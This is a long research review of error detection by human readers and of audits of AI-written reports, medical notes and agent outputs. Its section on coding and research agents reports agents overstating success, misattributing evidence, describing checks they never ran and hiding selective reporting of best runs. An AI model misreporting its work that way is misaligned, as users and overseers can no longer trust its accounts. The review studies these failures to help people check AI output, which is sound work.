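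Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, used the same method on a larger scale. They recruited 607 *BMJ* reviewers and sent them three test papers over the course of the study, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* cites an editorial with a more extreme result, from 260 readers of a clinical trial report with 39 discrepancies.

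| Readers | Errors in the paper | Average found | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee's reviewers | 8 | 2 | 75% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 major | 2.58 | 71% |
| Second paper | 9 major | 2.71 | 70% |
| Third paper | 9 major | 3.0 | 67% |
| The 260 readers | 39 | about 2 | 95% |

The averages are all between two and three, although the number of errors available ranged from eight to 39. This may be a coincidence, since the errors differed in kind. It may also be because a peer reviewer has to reach a verdict, and two serious faults are enough to reject a paper. Reviewers who stop there may have noticed more errors than they reported, in which case these miss rates would overstate how much a fact-checker, who has to clear every line, would miss.

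That excuse doesn't apply to the reviewers who did not reject the test papers. The error that reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, meaning the researchers had not assigned patients to treatments by chance. Over 60 percent of the reviewers who rejected a paper pointed it out, but fewer than 40 percent of those who did not reject it did so. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to expect reviewers to catch most major errors, particularly those about a study's context. A reader probably needs to know other research to notice these, since nothing on the page looks wrong.

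The reviewers weren't especially hurried. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which pools several trials, gives their average time per paper as 117 minutes with training and 109 without. So experts reported less than a third of a paper's major errors after spending about two hours on it, the same time the reader of the AI report has.

One group of reviewers attended a face-to-face training course, another worked through a package at home, and a control group did neither. ASAPbio reports that both trained groups initially found slightly more major errors than the control group, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. The trained reviewers also became more likely to recommend rejection, so the training may have made them somewhat harsher as well as better at finding errors.

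### Three readers, three lists of errors

People can miss errors at the same rate without missing the same ones. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* measures this well, because three scientists separately read the same 100 trial reports, looking for contradictions that nothing in the report could explain. They typically spent 23 minutes on each report. A senior scientist then reviewed the findings, and a discrepancy counted only if all four agreed on it.

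*Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* lists 479 discrepancies. Of these, 62 percent were spotted by just one of the three scientists, 16 percent by two, and 14 percent by all three. The senior scientist added the remaining 7 percent. Based on these figures, one reader working alone found 46 percent on average, two readers between them found 72 percent, and three found 93 percent.

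These shares overstate how much each person caught, because the 479 discrepancies exclude any that all four people missed. Even so, each of the scientists missed more than half, although they were looking only for contradictions and could find them without opening another source. Adding a second reader increased detection far more than any of the training courses did for peer reviewers.

### The low-prevalence effect

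The *BMJ* test papers had 14 errors each, but errors are rare in a good report, and people miss a larger share of rare things. Wolfe and colleagues showed this with an artificial baggage-screening task in which volunteers decided whether each image in a series contained a target. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images had one and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of items examined that contain a target.

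Searchers might miss rare targets more often because they become worse at distinguishing them from other items, or because they want more evidence before reporting one. To separate these explanations, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Rarity had no consistent effect on people's ability to distinguish targets from other items, but it made them much more reluctant to report one, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. The true average may be lower, because the largest shifts tended to come from small studies and the team could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

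Searchers also give up sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes eye-tracking studies in which people looked at fewer objects per image as targets became rarer. They therefore miss some targets because they never look at them, and others because they look and decide nothing is wrong.

Experience doesn't seem to protect against misses. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals (radiologists and airport security officers). *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates at work as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners. Rarity alone can't explain those rates, since a tumour or a well-hidden weapon would be hard to see however common it was.

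In most of the meta-analysis's low-prevalence conditions, targets appeared on 2 to 5 percent of trials. The rough estimate for newspapers, 3.5 percent of claims wrong, falls in the same range. If checking claims in a report were like screening bags, errors would be rare enough for the laboratory effect to be strong.

### Whether better AI text is harder to check

*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing*, an opinion article from May 2026, describes a paradox in which advances in AI may remove the obvious errors from a text and leave more of the kind that people fail to recognise. The authors put a trap in the material they gave ChatGPT, and it fell for the trap, although it raised a caution when they asked for confirmation. They say the test was too small to support firm conclusions.

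Rarity is the weaker of the two ideas behind the worry. Suppose a new model makes two errors in 200 claims where the old one made twenty, and the reader's miss rate rises from 10 percent to 40 percent because errors have become rare. On average, the reader used to miss two errors and now misses 0.8. Since the number of errors fell tenfold, the miss rate would also have to rise tenfold to cancel the improvement. Wolfe's volunteers missed about four times the share of targets when targets became fifty times rarer.

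The kind of error left behind matters more. If the reader would have caught all eighteen of the errors that disappeared, such as dead links and impossible dates, the same two errors are left after checking. The reader has saved some time, but the checked report is no more accurate. The reader has also lost a warning, since a dead link used to be a reason to look harder at the paragraph around it.

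Experiments with AI output suggest that people miss plausible errors even when errors are common. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the 18 drafts (22 percent) contained errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and the doctors sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

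In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants worked on programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes produced code with a silent defect. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence of it. In an earlier study, 12 users accepted plausible output without much evaluation and realised this only in retrospect.

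Neither experiment settles whether better text makes people worse at checking. To test this, researchers would have to plant the same subtle error in two versions of a report, one otherwise clean and one with some obvious mistakes, and compare how often readers catch it. The results do suggest that a reader's feeling of having checked carefully is poor evidence that the text is sound.

### Fatigue and the end of the shift

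People also get worse at detecting something the longer they watch for it, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that detection falls as signals become rarer and monitoring periods get longer. The classic experiments used signals that appeared only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts them with screening work, where an image stays in view until the examiner moves on. Text also stays in view, and a reader whose attention lapses can reread it, so the laboratory decrement may overstate the problem for people checking text.

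Restaurant inspections are a closer comparison. In *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) analysed the records of inspectors who check food businesses for local health departments. The online supplement to the published version reports 12,017 inspections, which took 63 minutes on average. Ibanez and Toffel compared different visits by the same inspector to the same business, so a lenient inspector or a permanently dirty kitchen could not explain differences between those visits.

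Inspectors cited 3.15 percent fewer violations with each further inspection in a day. Ibanez and Toffel favour tiredness as the explanation. The businesses' earlier records showed no pattern of inspectors leaving the cleanest places until last that could explain the drop. The inspectors also thought it unlikely that kitchens get cleaner during the day, since more customers mean more mess, and Ibanez and Toffel adjusted for the time of day anyway.

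Pressure to finish also seemed to matter. Inspectors recorded 5.07 percent fewer violations when an inspection might run past their usual finishing time. This result is less secure because it was no longer statistically significant when Ibanez and Toffel adjusted for each hour of the day separately.

These effects are small compared with the miss rates in the *BMJ* experiments. The decline reaches about 12 percent by the fifth inspection of the day. Checking a report for two hours is equivalent to two inspections, so at the inspectors' rate, a checker would find about 3 percent less in the second hour than in the first. Checking text could be more tiring than walking round a kitchen, and we can't tell from the records how many violations a fresh inspector overlooks. But on this evidence, fatigue is a bigger concern for someone who checks reports all day than for someone who spends an afternoon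 checking one.

After inspecting a business whose hygiene had clearly deteriorated, inspectors also cited about 8 percent more violations at the next business. Inspecting one that had clearly improved had no detectable effect on the next inspection. A reader might therefore start with the section most likely to contain mistakes, while still fresh. Finding an error early could also make them stricter with the rest.

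### Which remedies work

Airports use seeded errors every day through a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find the real ones.

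Their student volunteers searched screens full of Ls and Qs for a T or an O. In one experiment with 32 students, the team added extra screens that always contained a target and gave feedback after each one. The share of real targets the students found rose from 68.0 to 75.6 percent, and false alarms did not change significantly. In another experiment, the target on every extra screen was the same letter, and students got better at finding only that letter.

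This limits what planting errors can do for a reader of reports. If a colleague slips some wrong dates into a report, the reader will probably get better at noticing wrong dates, but may still miss a sentence that overstates what a study found. The method also takes time. In the two-letter experiments, planted screens made up about a quarter of the work, which would be half an hour of a two-hour check. Somebody also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them afterwards. The method makes more sense for a team that checks reports every week.

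Older attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect mostly failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including making people wait before they could answer. Detection improved only when people had bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback, which also raised false alarms. A false alarm is more disruptive at an airport, where it means searching a bag while the queue grows, than in a report, where it usually means looking up a claim that turns out to be right.

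Some evidence suggests that smaller batches don't help people find rare targets. The effect of rarity did not shrink when experimenters showed people half of each display's items at a time, or when they showed people which parts of the screen they had not yet looked at. By analogy, dividing a report into short sections is unlikely to make a reader better at noticing rare errors, although it may still help with tiredness.

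The evidence that a second reader helps is mixed for searching and better for documents. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which a second searcher reduced the low-prevalence effect and another, by Wolfe, in which it did not. Wolfe's pairs worked together on the same search. The three scientists who read the trial reports worked separately, and most of what each added was something the others had missed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

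Two people who read separately can also estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds ten errors and the other finds eight, with four on both lists. The second reader caught four of the first reader's ten, or 40 percent. If that is the second reader's usual rate, the eight errors they found are 40 percent of a total of about 20. Together the readers have found 14, so around six remain. The real number is probably higher, because both readers tend to catch the same easy errors, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

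Breaks have less direct support. Ibanez and Toffel cite a study of eight judges who became more likely to refuse parole as they made more decisions in a day, though the effect eased somewhat after a food break. Refusing parole is very different from overlooking a mistake. More usefully, Becker and colleagues suggest tracking how many planted targets a person catches and calling a break when that number drops.

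The case for checklists comes largely from surgery. Ho, Sherman and Wyman trace how enthusiasm spread from there to the idea that checklists could improve complex decisions in what the surgeon and author Atul Gawande called "virtually any endeavor". The restaurant inspectors are a reason for caution, since they followed detailed procedures and still recorded fewer violations as the day went on. A checklist can remind a tired reader to check the quotations without ensuring that they compare each one word for word.

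### Scanning a page and looking up a claim

All these miss rates come from reviewers, doctors, screeners and inspectors, so applying them to fact-checkers is an inference. Accounts from checking desks describe tight deadlines and capped hours but don't measure how many more errors got through as a result.

The inference is weakest for rarity, because a traditional fact-checker goes through every claim, while a screener scans a crowded image for something that is probably not there. A *New Yorker* checker draws a squiggly line through each confirmed claim on the proof, so any unconfirmed claim stands out at the end. In the experiment with 32 students, they missed 32 percent of the targets when they had no planted screens to help them. They never looked at 17.8 percent of the targets, and they looked straight at the other 14 percent or so without recognising them. Underlining every claim guards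 against the first kind of miss, but it doesn't stop a checker from opening the right source and misjudging what it says.

Looking up a claim is a matching task, in which the checker compares two things and decides whether they agree. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment on matching unfamiliar faces, where rare mismatches became harder to catch only when people got feedback on their accuracy, probably because a long run of "correct" taught them how rare mismatches were. Someone checking a report alone gets no such feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead began to count milder cases as examples of the thing that had become rare. A reader with a nearly faultless report might therefore start marking trivial differences in wording as errors, which wastes time but doesn't let errors through.

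Reviewers seem to agree more when they compare documents than when they read for mistakes. *Discrepancy review* describes a trial in which pairs of reviewers separately compared research manuscripts with the researchers' preregistered plans. Their reports were fairly similar on substantial discrepancies and less so on minor ones, whereas most of the contradictions in the retraction study were each found by only one reader. The comparison is loose, because the two studies measured agreement differently and two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. Time pressure still led to missed problems. One reviewer admitted to rushing two of the reviews, and accepted that there were major problems after the other reviewer pointed them out.

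Looking things up protects less against fatigue. Restaurant inspectors also check specific items, such as a freezer's temperature or a label, and they still reported less as the day went on. After confirming fifty claims in a row, a checker may begin to read only as far as the sentence with the matching number and skip the next one, which says that the number applies only to men over sixty.

Most readers can't look up two hundred claims, so they will scan at least part of a long report. For that part, it may help to pick the claim on each page that looks least secure and open its source, rather than ask whether the page contains an error. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the item that most resembled a target instead of saying whether one was present, and this eliminated the low-prevalence effect. The method wouldn't work for airport screening, because it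 would flag an item in every bag. When other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was a target, the effect came back. A reader can replace that second decision with a lookup. None of these experiments tested this with text, but a twelve-page report would need only twelve lookups.

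## Audits of long AI outputs: how many claims are wrong, and which

To pick the claims most worth looking up, a reader needs to know what AI systems tend to get wrong. Researchers find this out through audits, in which they split a document into claims, look for evidence for each one, and label the claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable. FActScore, a 2023 benchmark, did this with biographies. Its scores describe models that are now several generations old, but recent audits follow much the same steps.

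### How a claim audit works and where it errs

Splitting a text into claims is worthwhile because people who judge it as a whole tend to forgive a single false sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, compared people's verdicts on AI-written summaries with sentence-by-sentence verdicts from five language models. One false sentence should have been enough to fail a summary, but on two of the four collections, people's verdicts were closer to an average of the sentence ratings, whichever model did the rating. There were weaker signs of the same habit in the other two. The team also reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had passed, and found that 61 were unfaithful to the source. A colleague's opinion that a report "looks accurate" is therefore weak evidence about any one claim in it.

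The splitting goes wrong fairly often. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a system for checking answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 split passages examined by hand, most of them minor. The most common problem, found in five passages, was a slight change of meaning. Leaving a compound claim whole is a more serious error. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a recurring mistake was to accept such a claim on evidence for only part of it. In the invented sentence about the supermarket chain, software could confirm the 8 percent from an annual report and also accept the explanation about store closures without checking it.

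Sometimes an auditor can't check a claim because the evidence is unavailable. *Beyond the Text* (2026) covers 188 collections of code and results produced by AI research agents, and 92 of them lacked what an auditor would need, mostly a dataset or a trained model. An auditor can exclude such claims or count them as failures, and this choice can greatly change the error rate.

### Medical notes from three AI scribes

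An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note that the doctor signs. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and collected 565 notes. The consultations involved no real patients.

An AI model read every note twelve times, looking for one kind of error on eleven of the readings and for anything else on the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third model settled disagreements. The 618 findings that survived came from 177 notes, or 31.3 percent of all the notes. Several findings often described the same error, and the team estimates there were about 265 distinct errors.

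Two doctors checked samples of the results and upheld 32 of the 33 surviving findings they saw. But they also upheld all 13 rejected findings that the team had mixed in without telling them. The doctors may have been inclined to accept whatever they were shown, but if they were right about the rejected findings, the one-in-three figure leaves out many real errors.

Fox and colleagues measured how much the error rate depends on the reviewer's instructions. For a fifth of the notes, they had one of the reviewing models repeat its work with only one instruction changed. The original instruction was to refute a proposed error whenever that was defensible, and the new one was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The model accepted 9.3 percent of the proposed errors under the original instruction and 79.0 percent under the new one, which raised the share of notes with at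 least one error from 27.8 to 96.5 percent. An error rate therefore means little unless the auditor also gives the standard for counting something as an error.

The strict review also favoured errors that are easy to prove.

| Kind of error | Proposed | Survived strict review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 32.2% |
| Invented content | 395 | 24.6% |
| Wrong person or source | 135 | 20.7% |
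| Wrong or invented timing | 366 | 10.7% |
| Missing fact | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility recorded as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but has to use judgement to decide whether a missing fact belonged in the note. The newspaper reporters Tillinghast studied likewise accepted far more complaints about facts than about judgement. Any audit's list of confirmed errors is therefore likely to overrepresent wrong numbers and underrepresent omissions and overstatements. A reader who used that list to decide what to check first would look hardest for the errors that are easiest to prove.

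The largest group of surviving findings concerned allergies and medication. The next largest was invented identity details. The scribes supplied names and sexes that nobody had mentioned, and one note called a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Two of the products also described telephone conversations as physical examinations. The scribes had no access to patient records, which explains some of the invented names and dates. Without those two groups, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8 percent.

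### What coding agents say about their own work

Coding agents write and change software, then report what they did. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 of these reports from real sessions with developers and compared each one with the log of the agent's actions. They call a claim unfaithful if the log contradicts it or doesn't support it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24 percent), and 100 of those had more than one.

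Yang and colleagues don't report what share of claims were unfaithful, but it can be calculated from their published scores for an error detector tested on 2,356 of the claims. About 480 of those, or one in five, must have been unfaithful.

To find out what kinds of claim go wrong, they sorted a separate collection of 339 claims into four categories, with a few claims belonging to more than one. A user had challenged each of these claims, and the agent had then admitted it was wrong or unsupported.

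- **Overstated success (69.3 percent).** An agent reported "Done" after 225 tests had passed, but it had sent the finished code to the wrong place.
- **Misreported observations (13.3 percent).** An agent said a to-do list had grown from six items to 14, when it had grown to ten.
- **Faulty technical explanations (12.4 percent).** An agent blamed one component for an audio player's silence, though nothing it had seen singled out that component.
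- **Misattributed evidence (8.3 percent).** An agent announced that a new version was "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check on the old version.

The 69.3 percent may be too high for work reports in general. Users are more likely to notice that a program still doesn't work than that a count is wrong, so a collection of challenged claims will contain more errors of the first kind. But the examples show why these errors are hard to catch. The 225 tests had passed, so a reader who checked only that would have found the report accurate.

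A research agent can also describe work it never did. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reported cataloguing 44 passages from two historical texts to check its main analysis. The agent's code contained no such catalogue. An AI grader gave the report full marks without comparing it with the code.

### Research reports: missing citations and invented sources

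*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests AI research systems on 50 report-writing tasks. Its software splits each report into claims and sorts them by where the evidence should be. In one example, a report on solar cells cites a source for a sentence about laboratory efficiency. The next sentence explains the gain in efficiency and relies on the same source without citing it. A later sentence says the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane, and nothing in the report supports that claim.

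Of the claims that a source in the report could support, 62.5 percent carried their own citation. The rest relied on a citation elsewhere in the same section or in an earlier one. A reader who checks only the sentences with links will therefore skip more than a third of the claims that could be checked against the report's sources. The hurricane claim is in neither group because there is no source to compare it with.

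Two people also checked 100 of the claims against their sources by hand. They found 82 supported and five unsupported, and presumably couldn't open the sources for the other 13. About 6 percent of the 87 claims they could judge were unsupported, though with so few claims the real rate could easily be 3 or 12 percent. The tested systems used models from 2025, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Completely invented sources have become rare in some settings. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave three models with downloadable weights unsolved biomedical questions and access to research databases. Of their 4,863 citations, about 35, or 0.7 percent, pointed to records that don't exist. Jeong's first count was more than ten times too high because the software had treated temporary connection failures as missing papers, so it is worth retrying a dead link before deciding that the model made up the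 source.

The rate is higher in some cases. One of Jeong's three models, GLM-5.1, invented about 15 percent of its identifiers, mostly registration numbers for clinical trials. Jeong also cites a study of mathematical writing in which models invented almost 54 percent of the references. Access to a good database probably explains much of the difference, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

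### Real sources that don't support the claim

The more common problem in Jeong's audit was a real paper that didn't support the claim. Based on the title and abstract of each cited paper, an AI judge rated 15.9 percent as giving no support, 46.7 percent as giving partial support and 37.4 percent as giving full support. An AI judge from another company rated 10.6 percent as giving no support. People without medical training who checked a small sample flagged fewer citations than the AI judges did, and no medical experts have checked them yet.

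In one case, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91 percent effective against symptomatic disease and cited an ophthalmology paper that never mentions vaccines. The figure was roughly right, and the model's text named the correct trial. A checker could catch the citation error by reading one line of the abstract, but not just by confirming that the link works.

*BizSage* (2026), which describes a business research system, reports that about 40 percent of the valid citations from a rival, InternAgent-1.5, came from unrelated fields. BizSage's developers had an interest in making a competitor look bad, but they describe the same problem Jeong found.

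Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced where such errors enter in three open-source research systems. In these systems, several AI agents pass material to each other: some search, some take notes and one assembles the report. The researchers compared sampled sentences from each agent with the material it had received. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1 to 15 percent of sentences. In a system called AI-Q, an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62 percent.

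The agent that assembled the text introduced 84.7 percent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31 percent of that agent's errors were statements its material didn't support. The rest were citation errors, such as dropped references. Many of the sentences with faulty citations may be true, but readers can't confirm that from the citations.

### Numbers from the wrong experiment

Numbers go wrong in much the same way. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) compared research papers by nine AI agents with the files the agents produced while doing the work. They labelled 256 numbers by hand and found 53 that the files did not support as reported. Of these, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to something else, and six did not appear at all. One agent reported a measure of spread as an error rate. Another credited its new method with a result from the old method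 it was supposed to beat. A third reported the result of a single run as the average of three.

Searching for the number is therefore a poor test. When the team's software accepted any number that appeared somewhere in the files, it let through 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported numbers. Someone who searches a cited page for "8 percent" and stops at the first match is using the same test. The checker also has to read what the 8 percent measures, for whom and in which year.

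After adjusting for how it chose its samples, the team estimated that between 23 and 31 percent of the numbers could not be traced to the right result. The agents differed greatly. An AI judge had already assessed all 135 papers for integrity and passed 21. OpenAI's astra-6 wrote 11 of those, and six of the nine agents wrote none. The judge was also an OpenAI model, but on a sample of 30 papers, a judge from Anthropic ranked the groups of agents in the same order, although it passed twice as many papers. A reader may therefore learn more about a report's numbers from knowing which model wrote it than from the report itself.

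Alfaqeeh and colleagues also suspect that some agents get their headline numbers right but are less careful with the rest. The judge, which checks only a few numbers per paper, rated Claude Opus 5.5 highly. Software that tried to trace every number could confirm only 14 percent of that agent's numbers, compared with 76 percent of astra-6's. The software fails to confirm many good numbers, and the team treats its suspicion as a hypothesis. If it is right, a reader who checks only the figures in the summary will overestimate the reliability of those in the body.

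### Accurate claims that mislead by omission

A report can also mislead when every claim in it has a sound source, and auditors have measured this problem least. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that no benchmark yet traces a claim from its citation to the passage cited and the reliability of the source. Even a benchmark that did this would not show what the report had left out.

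The best evidence comes from models' accounts of their own experiments, where a model can overstate a result without inventing any data. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical experiments, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluator corrected for that selection. A checker who looked up each reported score would have found it in the files, but would have needed to ask how many other runs there had been to catch the problem.

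There is no comparable figure for ordinary research reports. By the strict standard, the medical scribes left something important out of 15.4 percent of notes. Missing information was also the most common complaint about American newspaper stories, so human writers have the same weakness.

### Where errors cluster, and what desks check first

The table gives these audits' rough error rates for individual statements, but the audits don't produce a single error rate for AI documents. The table also includes a 2025 study, cited by Fox and colleagues, in which 50 doctors looked for invented content in 12,999 sentences of AI-written medical notes.

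| Material | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical notes, 2025 study | Sentence with invented content | 1.5% |
| Research reports (Han and colleagues) | Claim its source doesn't support | about 6% |
| Biomedical answers (Jeong) | Real citation that gives no support | 11–16% |
| Coding agents' reports (Yang and colleagues) | Claim the log contradicts or doesn't support | about 20% |
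| Agents' research papers (Alfaqeeh and colleagues) | Number not traceable to the right result | 23–31% |

Most of these rates are higher than the rough estimate of 3.5 percent for newspaper claims, but the comparison is biased against the models. An unsupported claim may be true, and the people who reported newspaper errors could not compare the story with the reporter's notes. The low rate for medical notes comes from researchers with ties to a company that sells such products. The table suggests that errors are more common in some AI documents than in the experiments on rare targets, so rarity may be less of a problem for the checker than it first seemed.

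Two patterns recur in audits of different kinds of documents. The first is real material attached to the wrong thing, which Jeong found in citations, Alfaqeeh and colleagues in numbers, and Yang and colleagues in test results. The second is overstatement of what the system did or established. It dominates the admitted errors of coding agents, and it also appears in the improvements claimed by the InnovationEval agents and in the scribes' telephone examinations. The judge's most frequent objection to the papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied was that the text didn't match the code.

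The evidence for other patterns is weaker. The finding that errors increase when a system combines several documents comes mainly from one of the three systems that Hirsch and colleagues tested. Evidence on quotations is surprisingly thin, given how often they cause scandals. When *mimeo* (2026), which compiles experts' published advice for AI agents, ran without the step that compares quotations with their sources, two of 36 quotations were invented. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists who assessed AI peer reviews listed five complaints under misquoted or invented quotations. Neither source supports a general rate of quotation errors.

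There is even less reason to think that errors are more common towards the end of a long document. The closest test, by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, looked at how long an agent worked. Longer runs went with lower integrity scores in the papers they studied, but the link disappeared once they controlled for the agent and the task. A reader therefore has no good reason to check the last pages more closely than the first.

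*Der Spiegel*'s list for checkers in a hurry begins with dates, contradictions, names and job titles. That order would work fairly well for the medical notes, where the scribes invented names and dates. It suits research reports less well, because a model can copy a name or a number correctly and attach it to the wrong study. Borel's list, which starts with accusations and sweeping claims, is closer to what these audits recommend. Neither list starts with what the author claims to have done.

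Someone reading an AI report should therefore look early at sentences such as "we reviewed all the available studies" or "the results were confirmed independently". These often sound like background, and a reader who ranks claims by subject may never reach them. If the system kept a log, checking them against it may take only a few minutes. If it didn't, the reader should treat them as unverified and see how much of the conclusion depends on them.

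## Studies of people checking with software help

The audits show what kinds of error to expect in an AI report, but the reader still has to find them. Software can go through two hundred claims in minutes and suggest which to check first. How much this helps depends on how good the suggestions are and whether people keep checking the claims the software doesn't flag.

### Twenty-two readers and one article

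In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (August 2026), Thinh, Du and colleagues watched 22 people check an article about the film industry against a dataset of 1,724 films. The study is a design probe, meaning the team built a working tool mainly to observe how people would use it.

The tool opened beside the article in the browser. Participants could highlight passages by hand or have an AI model highlight statements that depended on the data. To check a statement, they could question an AI chat assistant or run an automatic check, which wrote and ran code on the data and returned a verdict. They could also sort, filter and chart the data without AI.

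The software contributed 88 of the highlighted claims and the participants added 73. Some of those 73 may be claims the software could also find, because seven participants preferred to look for claims themselves before running it, and a highlight made by hand replaced the software's wherever the two overlapped. The other 15 participants started with the software's list, but few treated it as complete.

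Participants reached 6.0 verdicts on average in 24.3 minutes, or about one every four minutes. At that pace, a reader with two hours would check about 30 claims in a report with 200. Most reports would take longer to check, because these participants had the only source they needed already loaded.

| Tool | Claims on which people used it | Verdicts for which it helped most | Rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
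| Automatic check | 57.7% | 22.6% | 5.59 |
| AI chat | 58.3% | 35.3% | 5.14 |
| Chart builder | 67.3% | 30.1% | 5.59 |
| Data table | 28.8% | 12.0% | 5.27 |

People most often named the AI chat as the most helpful tool for reaching a verdict, yet gave it the lowest rating afterwards, so no tool was clearly the best. Participants regularly used the chart builder to test the automatic check's conclusion, opening it 55 times after the check had finished. One participant found charting "too much of a mental task" and had to rely on AI tools instead.

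The study provides little evidence about accuracy because the team knew the right answers only for the six claims it had planted in the article. Across 79 verdicts on those claims, participants agreed with the team 76 percent of the time, and the automatic check agreed with it 71 percent of the time. Both did well on the true claims, but on the misleading ones participants were right in 15 of 29 cases and the software in 12. Most of these mistakes were about one claim, that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling, which was based on the correct statistic that dramas have the highest average rating.

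Nobody checked the article without the tool, so the study can't show that the tool made people more accurate. Many participants had also seen the software's verdict before giving their own, so the 76 percent is a poor measure of unaided judgement. It is also impossible to tell whether the 88 claims or the 73 were the better ones to check. Participants' average confidence was 6.35 out of 7, although they got nearly half of the misleading claims wrong.

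### From a list of claims to a second opinion

A checking tool usually begins by extracting claims, and its later steps don't cover any claim it leaves out. One participant in the film study complained that the software "always detects a very, very long sentence" instead of the claim inside it. But splitting a sentence further can change its meaning, as the audits found.

The tool can then rank the claims by check-worthiness. The prototype that Liu and colleagues gave to fact-checkers did this and also let users describe their own filters in plain language. But a ranking by harm doesn't show which claims are likely to be wrong. Fact-checkers who used Meta's ranking tool complained that they couldn't see how it combined popularity with user reports, so they couldn't judge whether its priorities matched theirs.

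Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, uses AI to help its staff find claims to check. Liu and colleagues describe its tool, which monitors media and news outlets and picks out different kinds of claim, such as statistics, opinions and predictions. Because staff use the tool to check other people's claims, it is weaker evidence that AI can help a desk verify its own text. StatCheck, a tool for journalists, also retrieves relevant statistics, but the journalist decides the verdict.

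Retrieving evidence is the step that can expose a false claim. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker built at Google DeepMind that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons from them and gives a verdict. The checker's verdicts were 87.7 percent accurate on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual people recruited online, who could also search the web, averaged 75.1 percent.

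An automatic verifier can be accurate overall and still raise many false alarms. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an expert review of 606 flags that a verifier raised on AI answers about heart treatment. Of these, 284 (47 percent) marked real errors, 235 were the verifier's mistakes, and the rest came from differences between sources or between versions of the guidelines.

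Two-thirds of the confirmed errors were slightly wrong versions of real guidance, such as a different numerical threshold or a stronger recommendation. Ten percent were invented attributions. The verifier can evidently find subtle errors that a hurried reader would overlook. But the experts reviewed only what it had flagged, so the study didn't measure what share of errors it missed.

Software can also flag uncertain answers by having a model answer the same question several times. If the answers differ, they may be guesses. Jain and colleagues ran their checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62 percent or less, the checker was right 60.5 percent of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3 percent of the time. Leaving these sentences to people and the rest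 to the software raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

That is a good result for a reader short of time, because people had to look at only 15 percent of the sentences. But based on the published percentages, the checker was wrong about an estimated 236 sentences, and it was confident about roughly 125 of those. Anyone who reviewed only the doubtful cases would have missed more than half of its mistakes.

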